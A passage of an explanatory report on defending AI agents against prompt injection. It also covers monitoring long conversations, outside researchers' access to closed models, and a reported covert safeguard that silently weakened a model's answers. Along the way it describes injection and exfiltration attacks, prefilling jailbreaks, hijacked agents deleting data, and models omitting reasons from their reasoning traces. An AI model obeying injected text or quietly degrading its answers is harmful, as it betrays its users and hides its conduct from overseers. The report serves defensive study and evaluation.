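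The shop can limit messages to 300 characters with little inconvenience to customers, who don't need 100,000 tokens to report a missing parcel. The limit also leaves no room for hundreds of examples in one message. Length limits therefore make more sense in narrow products than in a general API.

### Gentler ways to handle long conversations

A product can reset a conversation when the subject changes, as Microsoft encouraged Bing's users to do. This removes confusion and any pressure on the model from earlier messages, but users have to repeat any earlier material they still need. Resetting also doesn't stop an attacker who has already split a task across conversations.

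Summarising old turns keeps more of the context than deleting them. It should also weaken attacks built up over many turns, because the model no longer sees each example in full, though this needs testing. However, a summary may leave out something important, such as an early mention of suicide. OpenAI's safety summaries preserve such details. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's new rules, developers who write their own summaries also have to avoid invalidating the model's earlier reasoning.

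A provider can check content more closely as a conversation grows instead of capping its length. The amount of processing depends on how often the checks run. If each turn adds 500 tokens, rereading the whole conversation after every turn means processing about 2.5 million tokens by the hundredth turn. Rereading it after every tenth turn reduces the total to 275,000, but a harmful exchange may go unnoticed for up to nine turns.

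When a user splits a harmful task across several requests, the check has to cover the user's whole history. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the monitor, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for the collected ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Large numbers of harmless requests still caused many false alarms, and the method fails if the provider can't connect a person's accounts.

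Timing matters more with agents, because a warning after the damage is of limited use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines the "harm window" as the period from an agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the harmful goal. Suppose an agent takes its first harmful step at message 40 and deletes a company's backups at message 55. A monitor that runs every ten messages could stop it at message 50. A cap of 30 messages would also prevent the deletion, but it would cut off every honest task that needs more than 30 messages.

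## How far can restricted tools limit the damage from a hijacked agent?

A two-line email can hijack an agent as well as a twenty-page one, so limiting the length of inputs does little to protect someone whose assistant reads their inbox. Developers who restrict an agent's tools assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what it can do when that happens.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and everything else it reads as text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Better training and filters make hijackings rarer without ruling them out. The expected damage is

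L = n × p × d

where n is the number of malicious messages the agent reads, p is the chance that one of them hijacks it, and d is the average damage a hijacked agent does. If a company's assistants read 1,000 malicious emails a month and 1% of these work, the company has ten hijackings a month. A model that is ten times harder to fool cuts that to one, which may still be enough to lose a customer database. Restricting the agent's tools puts an upper limit on d.

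Security engineers call this approach least privilege, meaning that each program gets only the access its task needs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a strict version for agents, in which untrusted text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building more limited agents.

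### Narrowing an email assistant

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant can read, send and delete email, and it can open web pages. One message comes from a stranger and contains hidden text that tells the assistant to forward a confidential contract. The employer could narrow the assistant's tools in several steps:

| Step | Attack it stops | Task it breaks |
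|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Forwarding the contract or deleting messages | Replying to anyone |
| Sending restored, to approved recipients only | Forwarding the contract to a stranger | Writing to a new customer |
| Typed arguments in place of free text | Pasting the contract into a message, or writing a colleague a persuasive lie | Any reply that needs a sentence of its own |
| No outside links | Passing data to a website through a web request | Summarising an article that a colleague linked to |
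| Human approval for sending | Messages that the employee recognises as wrong | Answering email overnight |

The assistant needs only read access to write the summary, so the restriction doesn't limit what it can do for the employee that morning. The stranger's message could still get the assistant to report falsely that a meeting is cancelled. Blocking outside links matters even for a read-only assistant, since a web request can carry data to whoever runs the site.

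The list of approved recipients can also block legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) measured this in a similar setting, an agent that handles bank payments. Limiting payments to known payees cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. The whole drop came from one legitimate first payment to a new payee, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But one of the two models tested had resisted every attack without the list, so for that model the list blocked a legitimate payment without preventing any attacks.

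The list also doesn't check what a message contains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a company's rules permit email, an injected prompt can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Typed arguments prevent most of this. If constrained decoding limits the assistant to 20 recipients, five standard messages, 30 dates and 16 half-hour slots, it can send only 48,000 different messages, each carrying at most about 15.6 bits. A message can't hold the contract at that size, though a hijacked assistant could still send a confirmation for the wrong day.

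Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that human approval can fail because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If the employee wrongly approves one bad draft in 20, an attacker who gets 20 bad drafts to the employee has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Approval should work better if the other steps have already removed most of the drafts the employee would have to check.

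### Choosing the tools before reading the mail

A fixed set of tools has to suit every task the employee might give the assistant. Another approach is to choose the tools for each request. AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, workplace chat, travel booking and banking, includes a defence called the tool filter that does this. Before the model reads any untrusted text, it sees the user's request and a list of all the tools, and picks the ones it will need. If the request is to summarise messages, it can pick the tool for reading email and leave out the one for sending it.

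The benchmark combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the tool filter cut the attack's success rate from about half to 7.5%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) later tested the filter on GPT-4o with a different attack. The filter cut that attack's success rate from 25.2% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 79.0% to 72.4%. During attacks, the agent completed more of its users' tasks with the filter (63.5%) than without it (56.9%), presumably because a hijacked agent often abandons the user's task.

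That is a good result for such a simple measure. Its main weakness is that the task and the attack sometimes need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which an attacker could also use. The filter also fails if the agent can't predict which tools it will need. It may fail in a long session too, because an instruction planted during one task could take effect during a later task that provides the tools the attack needs.

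Vague requests make it harder to limit the damage. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request left for outside material to decide. Attacks on GPT-4o mini with no defence succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more precise requests.

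Ma and colleagues also tested ten defences against an attacker who rewrites each injection after seeing whether it worked. One of them, Progent, uses a language model to derive rules for tool calls from the user's request. It kept the attacker's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request and reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. For many of the vaguest requests, Progent allowed only read-only tools. This blocked the attacker, but it must also have stopped the agent from doing some of what the user had asked for.

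### Fixed plans and separated models

The tool filter fixes which tools an agent may use, but the agent still decides how to use them after reading untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe designs that leave fewer of those decisions to the agent.

In the simplest of these, the agent commits to a plan. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a given address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can still change the text of the email, which depends on the calendar's contents.

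Another design gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a yes or no. If the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate model checks each file, and the software collects the files marked "yes". Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but can't cause other documents to be sent to a stranger. This works for sorting but not for writing summaries, since a summary needs free text.

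The dual-model design is more flexible. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, which the privileged model never sees. If the task needs an email address from somebody's message, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then have the software send an email to the address in VAR1 without reading what VAR1 contains, so instructions hidden there can't reach the privileged model.

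The dual-model design protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them, so anyone who controls the message can still supply the wrong address.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds this missing protection. It combines the two models with information-flow control, a method of labelling data by its source and checking the labels before the data goes anywhere sensitive. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Priya the room for tomorrow's meeting:

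1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program: find the meeting, extract the room, email it to Priya.
2. An interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. The quarantined model reads the calendar entry and returns the room.
4. The interpreter labels the room with its source and passes the label on to anything computed from it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the labels. It might require that the recipient came from the user and that Priya may see this part of the calendar.

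If the check fails, CaMeL doesn't send the email. A product could ask the user at that point whether to send it, and so interrupt people only in doubtful cases.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, including their own system, Kairos. These are their results for an agent running on GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
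|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL's 0.2% means that one attack in 629 succeeded, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The test exaggerates that loss for products whose users can approve blocked actions, because nobody could approve them during the test. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their adapting attacker. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

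Most of the loss in usefulness seems to come from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks the system completes. A company could leave the checks off and keep only the separation of the two models, but it would have little protection against false data.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. A filter trained to spot injected instructions detected none of them, since they contained no instructions. CaMeL's strict setting, which also tracks indirect influence, such as whether a step ran because of untrusted data, stopped them all. But someone has to write the policies, and according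 to the paper, writing complete ones is much harder for real systems than for a benchmark.

The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe two ways a program running inside CaMeL could leak a secret despite the checks.

### Newer designs that lose fewer tasks

Several systems from 2026 are designed to keep most of CaMeL's security with fewer drawbacks. One way is to make the rules more precise. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares two policies on AgentDojo. The first blocks any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context. The second checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate under both (1.5% and 1.7%), but the agent completed 32.2% of ordinary tasks under the first policy and 57.3% under the second.

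For example, the email assistant reads strangers' messages all day, so under the first policy it could hardly ever send anything. Under the second, it can still write to Priya after reading a stranger's message if the user named her. Even so, under the second policy the agent failed more than a quarter of the tasks that the undefended agent completed.

Other projects aim for stronger guarantees or simpler designs. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a programming language whose security properties they proved with a proof checker. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori let through two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does when run without its policy checks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents Tacit, which needs only one model and completes about as many tasks as CaMeL. The benchmark counted one attack on Tacit as successful,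 but it did the user little harm, because the agent had booked the right hotel and then quoted a review that mentioned the wrong one.

Kairos postpones the decision on whether to allow some of an agent's actions until there is more evidence of what they were for. The agent runs inside an isolated virtual machine, and a monitor at the edge of that machine checks every file the agent changes in the user's working directory and every network request it makes. The monitor blocks actions that a rule forbids and allows those it can trace to trusted sources. It holds most others while the agent carries on with a temporary copy of the files or a stand-in reply. A second language model or a person later decides whether the held actions take effect.

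When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every action it couldn't trace, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding those actions instead of refusing them raised that to 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security. This was the best balance of task completion and security among the systems they compared, but they ran each configuration only once and used simulated tools instead of a real virtual machine.

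Kairos offers less certainty than CaMeL, because its second model also reads untrusted text and can be wrong. Injections adapted to Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful ones targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. Kairos also reduced task completion more when tasks were more open-ended. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of these tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% reported for an agent with no defence.

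Limits on tools can also help an agent do its job. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* turned the written rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into software that blocks forbidden calls, such as a cancellation that the airline's terms don't allow. With no attacker present, the average success rate of agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The software returned the reason for blocking a call, so the agent could correct its mistake.

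### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a restriction of this kind as an optional ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations' accounts, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It counts as a deliberate safety measure because its stated purpose is to reduce the risk that a prompt injection makes ChatGPT pass private data to an attacker. OpenAI designed it for people such as executives and security teams, and says that most users don't need it.

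OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists what changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies and can't fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but users can still upload them |
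| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |

Most of these limits, like the email assistant's ban on outside links, are meant to keep data from reaching an attacker. If ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker who runs the website receives nothing. But the user may get an out-of-date page, or none at all.

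The mode does not block prompt injections. A stored page or uploaded file can still contain one, and OpenAI warns that the injection could make an answer wrong. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check a supplier's contract is therefore better protected against theft of the contract than against bad advice about it.

For organisations whose administrators manage their accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every connected app. The administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI gives them a rough ranking of the risks. OpenAI advises against any use of an app they don't trust, and against letting ChatGPT make changes through a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. Reading through a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but it gives an attacker more to steal. This ranking is useful outside ChatGPT too, because it depends on who can see the effect of an action rather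 than how harmless the action sounds.

Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This helps when a task needs live web pages, but an injection from the web could also do the most damage in such a chat. OpenAI gives no attack rates with and without the mode, so the argument for it is based on its design. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and accessed an entire chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

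### Network limits and approved addresses

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers decide separately whether Codex may use the internet, and if so, which domains it may reach and which types of web request it may make. OpenAI marks this setting "Elevated Risk". Without network access, a coding agent can't look up documentation or download a missing library, so many developers will want to allow at least a few domains.

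A list of approved addresses can fail even if the software enforces it perfectly. In January 2026, researchers got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to send them a user's files through an address on its approved list (Willison, 2026). The attack only required the user to give Cowork a malicious file. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

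A developer listing the addresses an agent may contact has to consider who can retrieve data sent to each one, as well as whether the company running it is honest. A company's internal server may be safe by this standard, but a public file-sharing site isn't, because anyone can open an account there. Many of the services that agents need most are also open to the public, so the developer may have to restrict which account the agent uses, or let it download from a service but not upload to it.

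### Browsers, shells and screens

All of these designs work best with narrow tools. The schema for a refund tool might have two fields, an order number and an amount, and the shop can set rules for both. The schema for a shell, the program developers use to type commands to a computer, has a single field that accepts any command, so checking that the field contains text doesn't restrict what the agent can run.

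A graphical interface has a similar problem. A model that clicks by giving coordinates on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels can make about two million different clicks, all of which fit the schema. The schema can't distinguish a click on "Back" from a click on "Pay now", because what a click does depends on what is on the screen at the time.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted two of the stronger defences, Progent and the central idea of CaMeL, to shell commands and tested them with five models. Neither produced a clear drop in successful attacks. These were simplified versions, so the result doesn't show that the full systems would fail too. It does suggest that good results on AgentDojo, where sending an email and paying a bill are separate tools, won't necessarily carry over to coding agents.

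Fixed plans are also harder to write for a general tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branching points, compared with about five calls and four branching points on AgentDojo. The planner has to write the whole plan before it sees the screen, so it must allow for pop-ups, slow pages and buttons in unexpected places.

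Kairos avoids the problem by checking the effects of the agent's actions rather than the tool it uses. Whether the agent calls a tool, types a command or writes a script, the monitor receives the result as a file change or a network request. This adds only about two milliseconds per operation. But these effects contain less information about the purpose of an action. The monitor can detect that the agent is sending data to a bank's website, but may need the details of the request to distinguish a payment from a search. Where a narrow tool exists, it is easier to write a good rule for that tool than for browser traffic.

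General tools can also make a model easier to misuse when nobody has hijacked it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 and found that some misuse that was absent or rare in text conversations appeared when the model operated a graphical interface. Refusals learned in conversation may carry over poorly to work done through clicks and forms, though the finding doesn't establish the cause. A provider that tests its safeguards only in text could overestimate how well they work in a browser. This risk is another reason for an online shop to give its assistant an order lookup instead of the screen its staff use.

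## What do outside researchers lose, and can special access restore it?

A company can test its own model through any interface it likes, but outside researchers usually have to use the one customers get. A provider that hides token probabilities from its rivals therefore also hides them from universities. Some providers make exceptions for people they trust, but they then decide who may examine their models and on what terms.

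### Four kinds of research and what they need

Token probabilities let researchers measure behaviour that is too rare to observe easily. Suppose an agent given a risky task goes ahead without checking once in 100,000 times, and the first token of its reply shows whether it will do so. If that token is among the 20 an API lists, a researcher can read its probability from a single request. A researcher who sees only text needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Probabilities also help researchers study calibration, that is, whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

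*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* required log probabilities, which were available from only two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI will shut both down in January 2027. Outside researchers can't repeat the study on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.6 Flash, because none of them returns log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol returns them when its reasoning is off, but an agent may choose different actions when it can't reason first.

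Prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue, allows researchers to study situations that rarely arise on their own. A researcher may want to know whether an agent admits its mistake after deleting the wrong folder. If the agent makes this mistake in one run out of 1,000, collecting 100 cases takes about 100,000 runs. With prefilling, the researcher can write an opening in which the agent has just made the mistake.

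*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used ordinary API access, including prefilling, to get every Claude model it tested to answer a set of harmful requests. Anthropic's API has rejected prefilling since Claude 4.6, so outsiders can't rerun the prefilling attack to see whether newer models resist it better. They can still make up earlier turns of a conversation, but Wang and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently if it detects that the turns are made up.

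Fine-tuning lets researchers build models with a known flaw, which they need to test methods of finding flaws. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Egler and colleagues therefore tested their auditing agent on deliberately damaged models, including versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for its GPT-6 models, so outsiders can't repeat the study on them. They might be able to run a similar study on Gemini 3.8 Flash if Google accepts the training data.

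Reasoning traces let researchers compare the reasons a model gives with its working. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time. Outsiders could have run the same test, because Anthropic showed customers that model's trace. For current models, outsiders get a summary of the trace at most. If a model mentions the hint in 25% of its traces and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions, a researcher will see the hint mentioned in 20% of the summaries and can't tell how many of the omissions came from the summarizing.

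### What researchers said in 2023

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted 66 safety papers by the access each required and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used a model that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Of the other 17 academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API, and two used a mixture.

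The access researchers needed depended on their subject. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people want. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone, and almost three quarters involved fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, needed the most access because researchers have to read and alter the model's internal activity. Evaluation needed the least. Interviewees thought people who could only send prompts and read replies could still do plenty of useful work, though large experiments could cost more than a university could afford.

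Seven of the 12 interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained that companies revealed too little about their models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then heard from several credible sources that the model had never had that training.

The paper counts are only a rough guide to what researchers need. Bucknall and Trager started with publications from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and added papers that cited them. Their sample therefore leans towards company research. It also can't include projects that people abandoned for lack of access, and the interviews suggest there were several.

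One proposal recommended a "research API" that would give trusted researchers logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, families of related models, more information about each model, and continued access to old versions. Since that proposal, providers have mostly reduced access to logits, sampling choices, and fine-tuning in their ordinary APIs.

### Can an auditor rely on queries alone?

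Missing access matters more in an audit than in ordinary research, because governments and customers may rely on the auditor's conclusion. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities |
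| White-box | Weights, internal activity and fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation and the company's own test results |

Their main objection to black-box audits is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular phrase out of a million candidates. An auditor who tries 10,000 of them has a 1% chance of finding it, but the training data might show it directly. An auditor with black-box access also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

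Several of these researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from deeper access, but that doesn't affect whether their argument about the number of prompts is sound.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how a system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. A reasonable answer is that they need it when they want to give reassurance, because queries can reveal a harmful reply but can't rule one out, however many safe replies come back.

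Later experiments give some support to the case for deeper access. In the CIFR tests of encoded fine-tuning attacks, a probe of the model's internal activity caught harmful requests that a moderation classifier missed. But a general-purpose language model given only the text did as well as the probe on most of the codes, so better black-box tools can partly substitute for deeper access.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite other experiments in which white-box methods exposed harmful behaviour that queries had missed. All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed one. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also argue for looking inside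 models. These works don't independently confirm each other, since Tlaie co-wrote both papers and Casper co-wrote the 2026 one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of a finished model comes too late for some risks. It gives the example of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, and says the attack arose much earlier in development. If that is right, auditors would still be unable to detect some of the most serious problems even if developers restored every missing API field.

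### Who gets more than an ordinary account?

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What it opens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researcher access programme (2023) | Researchers | Subsidised use of the models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes | Organisations that apply | Security work that the usual safeguards may block | The company |
| Safeguard tests by government institutes | The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI | Several versions of safety classifiers, with their scores, design and known weaknesses | OpenAI or Anthropic |
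| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | METR, an evaluation organisation | The model without its usual safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four organisations | Some internal models and training processes | OpenAI, by agreement with each |
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access for assessing systemic risks | The company that signed the code |

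A subsidy makes research cheaper but doesn't restore a field that the API no longer returns. The cybersecurity programmes loosen safeguards, but a commenter in *Model access for third-parties*, a forum discussion from mid-2026, knew of no equivalent for research on AI development. Another wrote that Apollo Research had no access to Claude Fable 5 without its strict filters on such work. Being an established evaluator of one company's models evidently doesn't guarantee access to another's.

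The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving evaluators a right of access, but it binds only companies that sign it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and the evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A company is exempt if its model has already proved comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Access can include logits, internal activity, reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

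The code doesn't say exactly what access is "appropriate". Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies, reasoning traces and versions without safeguards | Best practice |
| 2 | Also log probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning | State of the art |
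| 3 | Also full internal activity and custom training methods | More innovative than the state of the art |

On this reading, companies may often owe evaluators access to the log probabilities and fine-tuning that ordinary customers have lost. But this is the researchers' interpretation, and they accept that others could read the code differently. It also wouldn't help a doctoral student who wants to study calibration and isn't assessing systemic risk for the company.

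Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week in 2025. Access to log probabilities can partly compensate for a shorter evaluation period, because evaluators then need fewer samples for the same precision.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

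In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published that November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

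Both projects go well beyond what an API allows, but the assessors still have less access than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

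Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because an assessor who can't speak freely to employees may never learn which questions to ask.

### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A paragraph in its 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests, disclosed an unusual safeguard. When a request related to frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Anthropic would make the model's help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

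The safeguard depended on the subject of the request, so it was a content filter rather than an interface restriction. Anthropic's motives for it were mixed. In its system card, Anthropic said the model might speed up developers whose own safeguards didn't match the risks, but it also presented the measure as enforcement of its terms, which forbid customers to build competing models.

Anthropic handled requests about cybersecurity and biology differently, routing them from Fable 5 to a weaker model and telling the user. AI researchers wanted at least the same treatment, and many objected to any limit on their field. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging the research of others, which would increase its power over them. Behnam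 Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that medical research uses AI too.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) quotes the details in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, users would see this every time, and the API would return a reason.

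Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, and making it robust against that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms. This argument has some merit, since the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers relied on knowing whether each attempt had been blocked, which a hidden safeguard would not reveal.

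Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether, which the change did not do. The company also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version. In *Model access for third-parties*, one researcher reported that Fable refused a question about a paper comparing the human brain with AI training. Another had stopped using the model for some work because they worried that it was silently weakening the answers it did give.

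### Why an error is better than a wrong result

Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he lost more trust in Anthropic over the silent manipulation than he would have over an open restriction. Whether a restriction is silent or open also affects the research. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks to measure how well it can do AI research. Without safeguards, the model would solve 60. A safeguard affects 20 of the tasks, including 12 that the model would have solved.

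If the safeguard returns an error, the evaluator sees 48 successes in 80 tasks and knows that 20 results are missing. The true score must lie between 48% and 68%. That range is imprecise but correct, and the evaluator can ask the company for access to the missing results.

If the safeguard instead silently weakens the answers, the model might solve only two of the 20 tasks. The evaluator then reports a score of 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and has no reason to suspect a problem. Running 10,000 similar tasks would cut the standard error to half a point but leave the estimate at 50%. This error is dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is. A METR employee wrote in the forum discussion that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI research ability.

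The estimate of 0.03% of traffic is a poor measure of this risk, because a laboratory that studies how to train models could account for a large share of that traffic.

Interface restrictions can corrupt results in the same way. A researcher who compares three temperatures on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting, may conclude that temperature makes no difference. GPT-6.2 drops reasoning after an edit, which could make it look worse at long tasks than it is. Google and OpenAI disclosed these rules, but an error message would also reach people who haven't read the documentation.

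### The drawbacks of special access

A provider could give trusted evaluators accounts on which its safeguards are off or visible, while keeping the safeguards hidden from everyone else. Lambert argues that Anthropic should have set up such a programme for academics and people at nonprofits. But the company being evaluated usually chooses the evaluators.

A company's choice of which researchers get access can bias the results even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose five researchers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a certain fault. The chance that at least one finds it is 67%. If the company prefers researchers whose questions are less awkward for it, and each has only a 5% chance, that falls to 23%. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments protect against blind spots, but a company is poorly placed to pick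 the researchers most likely to find its own blind spots.

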